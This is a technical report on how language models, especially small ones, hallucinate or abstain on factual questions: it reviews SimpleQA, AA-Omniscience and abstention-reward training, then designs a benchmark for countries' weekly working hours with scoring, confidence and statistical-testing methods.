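Training aimed directly at the errors also seems to help. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025) fine-tuned a model to cite the right provisions and state the law correctly. The relevance of the cited statutes improved by 37.13% over the base model, but the truthfulness of its legal claims improved by only 6.56%, so finding the right source was apparently easier to teach than describing it correctly.

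For numerical answers, the most relevant result is in *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests models on predicting households' economic behavior. Fine-tuning reduced Qwen3.5-4B's relative error on numbers by 13%, and by 10% on questions about policy changes that the tuning data did not cover. Averaging 16 answers reduced the tuned models' error by a further 10% to 13%, but the untuned models' by only 1% to 3%. With averaging, the tuned 4-billion-parameter model beat much larger commercial models on these predictions. Averaging removes only errors that vary between answers, so tuning had probably reduced the bias that repeated answers share.

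### What this means for national statistics

None of these studies tested a small open model on official national figures before and after domain tuning. *NaijaFacts*, which did not test the base model behind its two adapted models, proposes training on statistical tables as a next step. The closest case is *KemenkeuGPT* (2024), which fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on questions about Indonesian government finances. Accuracy was 60% before tuning and 61% after. But GPT-3.5 is neither small nor open. It could also retrieve stored documents, so the result is weak evidence of how tuning affected the facts it had learned.

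A small model could probably learn a table of working hours. Kaplan and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model learned nearly all of its 8,000 new facts, and a table of one year's averages for 200 countries contains only 200. But they tested the new facts with the same questions they used in training, so the model may not have been able to answer differently worded ones. The table would also be out of date a year later, and training the model on it could make the model less accurate on other facts.

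Tuning on examples from some countries might also improve a model's figures for others, much as the probes that Buckmann and colleagues fitted on some places worked for others. If fine-tuning taught a model to write such estimates, its average error would fall, as it did in *HouseholdBench*. The model might then give 32.6 hours for the Netherlands instead of 36. That is much closer to Eurostat's 31.9, but it is still fabricated, and a reader would find it harder to spot.

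The medical and legal results are not enough to predict whether a particular economics model will do better or worse than its base model on official figures. Most of the medical comparisons used multiple-choice questions, which show the model the correct answer and rarely give it a reason to abstain. A model could gain several points on an economics exam because fine-tuning taught it the vocabulary, yet invent the Dutch average more readily than before because its training answers were full of figures it had not already learned.

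## Benchmarks that count abstentions: AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA

Most exams score an abstention the same as a wrong answer, but some benchmarks record the two separately. These benchmarks summarise their results differently, and two summaries can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### SimpleQA's three grades

OpenAI built SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used in their experiments. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. One person wrote each question and its answer, a second person answered it independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time, which rules out asking for the current length of the Dutch working week. At least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models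 also had to be wrong. The final set has 4,326 questions, and about 15% of the answers are numbers.

Another language model compares each reply with the reference answer and gives one of three grades:

- Correct: the reply contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- Incorrect: the reply contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
- Not attempted: the reply does not fully give the answer but does not contradict it either, as with "I don't know".

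Under these rules, the answer "I think it's 36 hours, but I'm not sure" would be graded as incorrect for the Netherlands. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on only two.

Results for two commercial models from 2024 show why the "not attempted" grade matters. GPT-4o-mini got 8.6% of the questions right and 90.5% wrong. Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% right and 19.6% wrong, and did not attempt the other 75.3%. Neither model had learned many of the answers, but GPT-4o-mini gave more than four times as many false ones.

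SimpleQA's summary score hides this difference. The F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the correct answers out of all questions and the correct answers out of those attempted, which simplifies to

F = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

The F-score is 8.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 8.2% for Claude 3 Haiku. It also rewards guessing, because an extra guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model at 8% therefore gains from any guess with more than a 4% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues point out a version of this loophole and suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead.

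### SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric

Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, for example about whether a distance was by road or by air.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google, 2025) reports further problems with SimpleQA. Many questions were near-copies of one another, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Almost a third of the answers were dates, so a model weak on dates would look weak on facts in general. The researchers removed near-duplicates and questions whose sources conflicted, and balanced the topics and types of answer. They also removed 809 questions because the publishers of the source pages restrict how AI companies use their sites. At several stages they favoured questions that leading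 models got wrong, and they ended up with 1,000 difficult questions.

The grading also changed. Numerical answers now have an accepted range, so for a reference value of 8,282 United Nations volunteers, any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 is correct. A reply that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted.

On average, the cleaned benchmark gave almost the same scores as the original. Removing faulty questions made it easier, and dropping the easiest ones made it harder again. The researchers chose the questions partly for being hard, so a score of 10% does not mean that a model knows 10% of the facts a user might ask about.

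GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, two cheap commercial models, each answered 10.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly. But GPT-5 Nano attempted 42.2% of the questions and Flash Lite attempted 84.0%, so their hallucination rates were 36% and 82%.

FACTS Parametric, another closed-book test from Google, has 2,104 questions about subjects that many people look up. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, required every answer to be in Wikipedia, which most models have probably seen in training. They added a fourth grade, "unknown", for cases where the grading model can't tell whether a reply matches the reference answer. As in Kalai and colleagues' comparison on SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got more questions right than GPT-5 mini (20.4% against 16.0%), but a smaller share of the answers it gave were right (22.9% against 49.6%).

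FACTS Parametric is a poor test for small open models. Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if five strong open models had all failed it, so any open model would probably look worse than it is. The published results of all three benchmarks also leave out open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while AA-Omniscience includes them.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, introduced the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark in November 2025. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer.

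The models have no search tools. They are instructed to give only the answer, and to be clear if they don't know it, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer." Few people add such an instruction to their questions, so models probably guess more in daily use than in this test.

A second model, originally Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the replies into four grades. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. A reply of 24.8 is correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and 25 is partially correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough. If the model replies that it doesn't know, the grade is "not attempted". Similarly, an answer of 32 hours for the Dutch average of 31.9 would probably be partially correct, and 36 would be incorrect. The grader's instructions are not fully consistent about numbers. The grader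 is told to accept 100.2 million where the reference is 100 million, but to rate 28.1 million as only partially correct where the reference is 28 million.

With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the three main measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The AA-Omniscience index runs from −100 to 100. Each wrong answer cancels out a right one, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

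A model that never answers scores zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged this weakness but considered it unlikely to matter, because even the most cautious of the 36 attempted 42% of the questions. Less than a year later, however, a small model attempted almost no questions.

### Which rate answers which question

Suppose three models each receive 100 questions. Model A always abstains, model B answers 19 questions and model C answers 90.

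| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong | 0 | 9 | 30 |
| Abstentions | 100 | 81 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| Error rate | 0% | 9% | 30% |
| Hallucination rate | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | none given | 47% | 33% |
| Index | 0 | 1 | 30 |

B has a much lower hallucination rate than C (9/90, or 10%, compared with 30/40, or 75%), but a larger share of the answers it gives are wrong (9 of 19, or 47%, compared with 30 of 90, or 33%).

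For a reader who has been given an answer such as "40.5 hours", the relevant measure is the share of given answers that are wrong. How often the model declines no longer matters, because it has already answered. On questions like these, an answer from C is less likely to be wrong.

The hallucination rate matters more to a developer whose program searches official tables whenever the model declines. It measures how often the model gives a false answer instead of triggering a search when it doesn't know the correct one. B would send 81 of the 90 questions it can't answer correctly to the search, while C would send only 10 of 40.

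Someone who fills in a table for 100 countries and publishes it unchecked should look at the error rate. B would leave 81 cells empty and put false figures in nine, while C would leave 10 empty and put false figures in 30. If the same person checked every figure against an official source, accuracy would be the most useful number, because C would save the most work.

Hallucination rates are also hard to compare between models because each rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly. If B learned the answers to 50 of the questions on which it now abstains, it would have 60 right, 9 wrong and 31 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 10% to 22.5%, although its number of wrong answers would stay the same.

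Similar reversals occur with real models. In the original AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 had 39% and 81%. Leaving out partially correct answers, these figures imply that about 58% of Haiku's answers and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong, so users had about the same reason to doubt an answer from either model.

### A 1-billion-parameter model with the lowest rate

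In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. It is a small open model with 1 billion parameters from the Chinese developer OpenBMB. G9v3-3B, whose name suggests 3 billion parameters, came next at 12%. Claude Fable 5.1, a large commercial model, had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

MiniCPM5-1B achieved its rate by answering few questions. It declined "the vast majority" of them and had an index of −1, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). A hallucination rate that rounds to 1% means that at most 1.5% of its replies were wrong. An index that rounds to −1 means that its right answers fell short of its wrong ones by at least half a percentage point. It therefore got at most about 1% of the questions right, or roughly 60 of 6,000.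 Leaving out partially correct replies, it answered at most about 2.5% of the questions, and at least 60% of those answers were wrong.

For G9v3-3B, the rate alone means that no more than 12% of its replies were wrong, but it doesn't reveal how many were right.

A user asked on MiniCPM5-1B's discussion page whether the model's result was a mistake, since it made the model look almost ideal for retrieving knowledge. OpenBMB, the developer, replied that it was not necessarily a mistake, but that a small model can get such a score by often refusing to answer. OpenBMB advised reading the score alongside the answer rate and accuracy, and said it had left the result out of the model's documentation for this reason.

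Most small open models make the opposite error. The table shows four of them. All its figures except MiniCPM5-1B's hallucination rate come from the May announcement or a later one by Artificial Analysis (2026). Any figure the company did not publish is calculated from the others.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Given answers that are wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
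| MiniCPM5-1B | 1 | at most 1% | at most 1.5% | 1% | at least 60% | −1 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.6 | 8% | about 20% | 22% | about 71% | −12 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 | 16% | about 69% | about 82% | about 81% | −53 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.8 | at most 6% | at least 88% | at least 88% | at least 94% | −89 |

MiniCPM5-2B attempted only 29% of the questions, while Qwen3.5 9B must have attempted at least 85%. Qwen3.5 9B's hallucination rate was almost four times as high, but it also answered twice as many questions correctly. When either model gave an answer, it was usually wrong. MiniCPM5-2B is the better choice for a developer who can add a search tool. Someone who has only the reply to go by should not believe either model on questions this hard.

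Size does not determine how often a model abstains. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of parameters but that larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, another small model, also did unusually well for its size. A 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenBMB released shortly before MiniCPM5-1B scored −85, so the difference between the two probably came from training. The documentation for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 1B* lists closed-book questions among its reinforcement learning data, which may be where the model learned to decline.

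A model can know a lot and still have a low hallucination rate. On the leaderboard for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis released in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and an index of 54. If both numbers are exact, it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, so about 7% of the answers it gave were wrong.

The lowest rate on the new leaderboard was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. MiniCPM5-1B was no longer among the three lowest, but it had not necessarily become worse. The company may not have retested it, and the two versions are not comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, omits questions that had become too easy or were already published, and uses a different grader.

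The company also includes AA-Omniscience in its overall ranking of models, where it counts for 15 of 100 points: 10 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucinations. In the invented example, model C would earn 7.25 points and model B 5.5. Model A would earn 5, a third of the available points, without answering anything.

These results don't measure national statistics directly. The questions are all in English, many of the sources come from the United States and Britain, and weekly working hours are easier to look up than most of what the benchmark asks. But the results show that small models of similar size can differ greatly in how often they decline to answer, so a test of official figures has to count abstentions for each model separately.

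### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried to teach two small open models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, to abstain. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to each question and training makes the replies with higher rewards more probable. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and "I don't know" earned a fixed reward r, which the researchers varied between runs.

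Like a penalty for wrong answers, this reward sets the confidence at which answering starts to pay. A model should give an answer with a probability q of being right only if

q > (1 + r) / 2

The main experiment used multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

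| Reward r | Confidence needed | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none set | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

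When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, abstaining is worth as much as a blind guess among four options, and neither model abstained. At 0.3, Qwen3 gave 17 fewer wrong answers and 17 fewer right answers per 100 questions. Its hallucination rate fell from 79% to 20%. Among the questions it answered, the share it got wrong fell from 29% to 18%, so it learned something about which questions to avoid.

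Jha and colleagues conclude that rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3 consistently reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, but their results only partly support this. Granite hardly changed at −0.25, lost two-thirds of its right answers at 0 and stopped answering at 0.3. Qwen3 gave more wrong answers at −0.25 than before training. The test set also had only about 100 questions, so each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points.

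They attribute Qwen3's steadier behaviour to better internal calibration, but its higher accuracy before training may be a simpler explanation. Before training, without the extra option, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right. If it answered everything, it would earn an average of −0.06 per question, less than the zero it could earn by always abstaining. Qwen3 got 67.5% right and would earn 0.35, slightly more than even the highest reward for abstaining. So even if neither model could tell easy questions from hard ones, Granite would earn the most by always abstaining and Qwen3 by always answering.

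This is a problem for national statistics because small models usually get them wrong. A model with the 15% accuracy that N-ATLaS had on English questions about Nigeria would get an average reward of −0.7 per question if it answered everything. Any reward for abstaining above −0.7 would make constant abstention the better policy, unless the model could recognise the few figures it had learned. Training could then produce a model that mostly abstains, like MiniCPM5-1B.

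The method failed in a different way on open-ended questions, which, like a question about weekly hours, have no list of options. Jha and colleagues trained Granite on mathematics problems with a reward of −0.25, and it still never abstained. Before training, it had answered "I don't know" to only 0.03% of the problems. At that rate, eight replies to each of 8,000 problems would include about 20 abstentions, too few for training to reinforce.

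The researchers therefore first trained the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". This taught the model to abstain, but not necessarily when to do so. On the medical questions, with a reward of −0.25, Granite's abstentions rose to 21%, but the share of wrong answers among those it gave barely changed, from 52% to 51%. The researchers also tried using "I don't know" only where the model had originally been wrong, much as Gekhman and colleagues did with unknown facts. With this method, the model got only 21.3% of the mathematics problems right and 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues think this happened because about 60% of the model's replies were abstentions after the first stage, and reinforcement learning could not reverse the effect.

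The table compares the versions of Granite on the mathematics problems.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% | about 100% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 34% |
| Random "I don't know" first | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% | 40% | 43% |

The version with random abstentions gave half as many wrong answers as the untrained model and lost 11 points of accuracy. Jha and colleagues consider this a success. Compared with the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, it gave only 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 problems and 31 fewer right ones. Its hallucination rate is much lower, but a user who received an answer would have more reason to trust it if it came from the version that never abstains.

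## Building a test: weekly working hours by country

None of the benchmarks described so far covers working hours, but a single official table is enough to build one that does. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a correct answer, because official figures for the same country can differ by many hours.

### Five measures of a working week

International terms for working time come from a conference of statisticians under the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. A draft of the International Conference of Labour Statisticians' *Resolution Concerning the Measurement of Working Time* (2008) defines these measures, among others:

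- Normal hours are those set by law or a collective agreement.
- Contractual hours are those in a person's own contract.
- Hours paid for include paid leave.
- Usual hours are those of a typical week over a longer period.
- Hours actually worked are those worked in the survey period. They include short rest breaks but leave out meal breaks, commuting and all leave.

Suppose a collective agreement sets a 40-hour week. An employee has a 36-hour contract and regularly works two extra unpaid hours a week. In the week of the survey, the employee takes a day of paid leave and so works 30 hours. The five measures give 40, 36, 36, 38 and 30 hours for the same person.

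Eurostat's averages of 33.9 hours for Germany and 31.9 for the Netherlands cover hours actually worked in the main job by people aged 20 to 64. Eurostat divides the total hours by the number of people who did some work that week. A day off therefore lowers the average, but someone who is away all week is not counted.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses a different method. According to its *Hours worked* page, it divides the total hours worked in a year, including those in second jobs, by the average number of people in employment. Weeks of leave lower this figure. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks and is away for the other eight counts as working 40 hours in Eurostat's average whenever they are at work. By the OECD's method, they work 1,760 hours a year, or 33.8 a week.

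The OECD warns that its data are suitable for following trends but not for comparing hours between countries in a given year, because sources and methods differ. A tester could use them to ask whether hours in Germany have fallen since 2015, but not whether Germans work longer than the Dutch.

In an undated older note, *Average number of actual weekly hours*, Eurostat also recommended against international comparisons because countries did not yet collect the data in the same way. In its article on 2024, Eurostat says that all countries in its labour force survey now use the same definitions and that the results are comparable. The current rules date from 2021, so a test that compares countries should avoid earlier years.

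### How one country's figure changes

The table gives seven official figures for Germany, all expressed as hours per week.

| What the figure covers | Year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Actual hours in the main job, everyone employed aged 20–64 | 2025 | 33.9 |
| All employees | 2025 | 34.0 |
| Full-time employees | 2025 | 39.9 |
| Part-time employees | 2025 | 21.3 |
| Usual hours, employees | 2024 | 34.6 |
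| Usual hours, everyone employed over 15 | 2022 | 34.7 |
| Annual hours per employed person, divided by 52 | 2025 | 25.6 |

The first and fifth figures are from Eurostat and the sixth is from Destatis. The second to fourth are also from Destatis, as reported in *Full-Time Workers Log Fewer Hours While Part-Timers Increase Hours in Germany* (2026) on the news site osna.fm. The last comes from the total of 1,332 hours a year in osna.fm's *Germany's Part‑Time Employment Hits Record 39.9% in 2025, While Full‑Time Jobs Shrink*. The 40.5 hours in the invented reply also appears in this series, as the average for full-time employees in 2015.

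Part-time work explains much of the difference in average weekly hours between Germany and the Netherlands. In 2022, Dutch full-time employees usually worked 39.4 hours and part-time employees 21.1, which Destatis describes as similar to the German figures, but the average for all Dutch workers was only 31.3.

In Austria, the choice between actual and usual hours matters more. For 2024, Eurostat reports an average of 33.9 actual hours, while Statistics Austria (2025) reports 35.4 usual hours. The definition can also change how countries compare. Germany and Denmark both averaged 33.9 actual hours in 2024, but usual hours were 34.6 for German employees and 34.0 for Danish employees.

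The year matters most where surveys are rare. Asia News Network's *Bhutan's working hours* (2025) describes an ILO ranking for 2024 that put Bhutan's average at 54.4 hours, a figure from a 2022 survey. Bhutan's national report for 2024 gives 50.26. A model that answered 50 for 2024 would be about four hours below the ranking's figure but close to the national report's.

Testers should also take reference values directly from the official table rather than from news reports. *Which countries have the longest and the shortest work weeks?*, an SBS News report from Australia based on ILO data, lists the United States as having the longest work week in the OECD, at 37.8 hours. But Eurostat's 2024 average for Greece, also an OECD member, was 39.8 hours.

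### Writing the questions

A complete question specifies the source, the population, the measure and the year, as in "According to Eurostat, how many hours a week did employed people aged 20 to 64 in the Netherlands actually work in their main job in 2025, on average, including part-time workers?"

Few users would write the short version of the prompt. They would ask how long people work in the Netherlands, so the test should also include that question and report its results separately. Before seeing any replies, the tester lists every official figure that would be a fair answer to the short version.

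The year to ask about depends on the purpose of the test. To find out what a model has retained, a tester should ask about figures published before its training data end, which for Gemma 4 probably means 2023 or earlier. Questions about 2025, like those in the examples below, show what the model does when the figure is too new to be in its training data.

For comparisons, the tester has to remove ties. Eurostat's short article on 2025 gives figures for eight countries, which make 28 pairs:

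| Country | Hours in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Greece | 39.6 |
| Bulgaria | 38.7 |
| Poland | 38.7 |
| Lithuania | 38.4 |
| Austria | 34.0 |
| Germany | 33.9 |
| Denmark | 33.9 |
| Netherlands | 31.9 |

Germany and Denmark tie, as do Bulgaria and Poland. Austria and Germany differ by 0.1 hours, which is hardly better than a tie because both figures are rounded survey estimates. Requiring a gap of at least half an hour leaves 22 pairs. These eight countries are at the two ends of the EU's range, so many of the pairs have wide gaps. A full test should use all 27 countries in Eurostat's database and report results for narrow and wide gaps separately.

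### Scoring a reply

Each reply to a comparison question needs at least three scores, one for the choice of country and one for each of the two figures. A reply can abstain on part of the question, for instance by naming Germany but declining to give numbers, so each score needs "abstained" as a possible result.

The tester has to set a tolerance for scoring the figures. LocalBench's tolerance of 2% would accept anything from about 31.3 to 32.5 hours for the Netherlands, a range that includes the previous year's average and the usual hours from 2022. For Germany, it would accept Austria's figure. A tolerance of 0.1 hours suits working hours better because it allows for rounding and little else.

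Even with this tolerance, some hits come from luck. A model that answered 33.9 for every country in the table would be right for three of the eight, Germany, Denmark and Austria. The tester should publish the model's score alongside the best score that a single repeated answer could achieve.

The tester can then compare wrong figures with the list of other official values to separate fabricated figures from those that are outdated or use another definition. But each value on the list makes accidental matches more likely. An answer of 40 for Germany is within 0.1 hours of the 39.9 for full-time employees, so the tester should check whether the model also gives 40 for Greece and the Netherlands before counting the answer as a real statistic.

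### Why a small relative error can be a bad result

WorldBench's absolute relative error, |a − b| / max(a, b), is small for almost any plausible answer about working hours. A model that answers 40 for Greece, Poland, Austria, Germany and the Netherlands would have a mean relative error of only 0.11, even though its answers don't distinguish between the countries at all.

The error in hours is easier to judge. The five answers are wrong by 0.4, 1.3, 6.0, 6.1 and 8.1 hours, an average of 4.38. Someone who knew only the EU average, 35.9 hours, and gave it for every country would be wrong by 3.7, 2.8, 1.9, 2.0 and 4.0 hours, an average of 2.88. A skill score puts the two together:

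skill = 1 − (model's mean absolute error / baseline's mean absolute error)

The score here is 1 − 4.38/2.88, or −0.52. A score of 1 means every figure is exact, zero means the model matches the baseline, and a negative score means it does worse.

| Answers for Greece, Poland, Austria, Germany, Netherlands | Mean relative error | Mean error in hours | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for all | 0.11 | 4.38 | −0.52 |
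| 35.9 for all | 0.08 | 2.88 | 0 |
| 41, 40, 35, 35, 33 | 0.03 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| The official figures for 2024 | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.95 |

All five answers in the third row count as fabricated under a 0.1-hour tolerance, yet they score well above zero on skill. A model that gives such answers has learned roughly where people work long hours, but a user who needs an exact number would still get a false one. The test should therefore report both skill and the share of figures within the tolerance.

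The baseline also needs to be chosen in advance. The EU average is a fair choice because anyone can look it up. A stricter one is the median of the five reference values, 34.0, which has a mean error of 2.50 hours and would lower the first model's skill to −0.75. If the model abstains on some countries, the baseline's error should cover only the countries the model answered. Otherwise the model's skill could rise or fall because of which countries it left out.

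### Varying the prompt

Small models often choose a country based on the order of the names, so the test should ask about every pair in both orders. A strict measure counts a pair as right only if the model picks the correct country both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first name would score zero. Wording can also affect the answer, so the test needs several versions of the question, half of which should ask which country has the shorter week.

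Each question should also appear with and without a sentence permitting abstention, such as "If you do not know, say so." Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 figures right without this sentence. With it, the model abstains on four of those 10 and on 66 of the 90 it got wrong. It has withdrawn 73% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones, so it can to some extent distinguish between them. If the two shares had been about the same, the sentence would only have made the model answer less often.

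Replies also vary by chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents a program for calculating the uncertainty of test results, notes that at ordinary temperatures a model's score can change between two runs by more than the published gap between two models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends repeated sampling to reduce this noise, and advises against changing the temperature just to make results steadier. Changing it would also mean testing the model at a setting people may not use.

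Repetition has limited value, however. With n unrelated questions and K replies to each, the standard error, which measures how far a score is likely to be off by chance, is

SE = √((V_questions + V_replies / K) / n)

V_questions is the variance between questions, and V_replies is the variance between replies to the same question. If these are 0.15 and 0.10, a test with 100 questions has a standard error of 5.0 percentage points with one reply per question and 4.1 with five. Even unlimited replies would only reduce it to 3.9, so adding countries would help more than adding replies.

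The comparison test uses 22 pairs in two orders, with four wordings and two kinds of prompt. Collecting five replies for each combination gives 1,760 replies. Asking for each of the eight countries' figures separately adds 320 and makes it possible to calculate internal consistency.

### Scoring stated confidence

After each figure, the tester can ask the model how likely it is, from 0 to 100%, that the figure is within 0.1 hours of the official one. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, compares these ratings with the results:

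Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − o_i)²

Here p_i is the stated probability for answer i, and o_i is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Overstating or understating confidence can't improve the expected score. If an answer has a true probability q of being right and the model states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q.

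The score also covers something that expected calibration error misses. Suppose a model gives ten figures and two are right.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for all ten | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% for all ten | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 20% for all ten | 0.16 | 0 |
| 80% for the two right ones, 10% for the rest | 0.016 | 0.12 |

The third model is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a reader decide which two figures to use. The fourth model's ratings do, and the Brier score is the only measure that ranks it first. In the first row, the Brier score equals the share of answers that are wrong. This will also be nearly true of small models that state near-maximum confidence almost every time, so their Brier scores will add little information beyond their error rates.

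Only answers the model gives have ratings, so the tester should report the number of abstentions alongside the score. The tester should also ask for every rating in the same way, since models tend to rate an answer higher when it is presented as their own.

### Checking the grader

A short program can read most of the figures, but it may misread replies that repeat numbers from the complete question. If a reply begins "For people aged 20 to 64 in 2025", a program that takes the first number, as WorldBench's usually did, would record 20 hours. Replies may also give a range, use hours and minutes, or state an annual total. A language model can handle more of these cases, though it makes mistakes of its own.

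When few answers are right, a grader that occasionally accepts wrong ones can distort the result considerably. Suppose a model gets 10% of the figures right, and the grader accepts 95% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The measured accuracy is

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14

so the model looks 40% better than it is. If a person has graded a random sample of replies, the tester can estimate the grader's two rates and work backwards:

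true accuracy = (measured accuracy − false acceptance) / (true acceptance − false acceptance)

In the example, the corrected accuracy is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 10%. The person should judge the replies before seeing the grader's verdicts, and the sample should include plenty of replies the grader accepted, which are rare in a hard test. If the sample over-represents accepted replies, the tester has to correct for this by weighting when estimating the two rates. Uncertainty in those rates also adds to the uncertainty in the corrected accuracy.

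### What ten questions can show

Users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, have published collections of about ten questions that expose a small model's "blind spots". These collections are quick to make, but they can't show how often a model fails.

Suppose someone asks ten randomly chosen questions and the model gets three wrong. The usual 95% interval for an error rate p is

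p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which gives about 2% to 58%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 11% to 60%. So the model might fail on one question in nine or on more than half. With 300 errors in 1,000 questions, the Wilson interval is 27% to 33%.

The usual formula does worst when the model makes no errors. With no errors in ten questions, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which implies that the model never makes errors, while the Wilson interval extends to 28%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual method tends to make error bars far too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

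Even the wide Wilson interval assumes that nobody chose the questions because of their results. *Nanbeige4-3B Base Model Blind Spot Dataset* contains ten questions chosen because a 3-billion-parameter model got them wrong. Its author may have tried 12 questions or 1,000 to find them, so the ten failures can't be used to estimate an error rate. They also can't establish the estimate on the dataset's page that 100,000 to 500,000 training examples would probably reduce such errors significantly.

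Two of its questions are comparisons. When asked whether the Earth or the Moon is larger, the model picked the Moon, the second option. When asked whether a shark or a dolphin is a mammal, it picked the shark, the first option. Each question presented its options in only one order, so we can't tell whether the order influenced either answer.

*Nanbeige Blind Spots Dataset* covers the same model and mixes two kinds of failure. At least six of its ten entries record the output only as "stuck thinking", so the model gave no answer. An endless reply is a nuisance to someone looking up working hours, but a false figure is worse because they could use it in a presentation.

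Small collections can also contain errors in the answer key or the grading. *blind spot analysis gptneo* lists ten prompts for GPT-Neo 1.3B, an old base model. The answer key gives Thursday as the day 100 days after a Monday, but the correct answer is Wednesday, because 98 days are 14 weeks. Two of the recorded outputs contain the right answer, including "The chemical formula of water is H2O", followed by more text because the model had not been trained to stop.

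Such collections are still a good source of ideas for tests. If a model picks the Moon in a size comparison, a tester has reason to write 200 size comparisons, ask each one in both orders, and count the errors.

### Comparing a model before and after tuning

Someone who has tuned a model on economics texts can ask the original and tuned versions the same questions. This makes the comparison more precise, because only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong count toward the difference between them.

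Suppose the test has 400 questions about weekly hours, covering 20 countries, five years and four wordings. The base model gets 120 right and the tuned model 100.

| | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 75 | 45 |
| Base model wrong | 25 | 255 |

Tuning lost 45 right answers and gained 25. If it had no real effect, each of the 70 changes would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

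(45 − 25)² / (45 + 25) = 5.71

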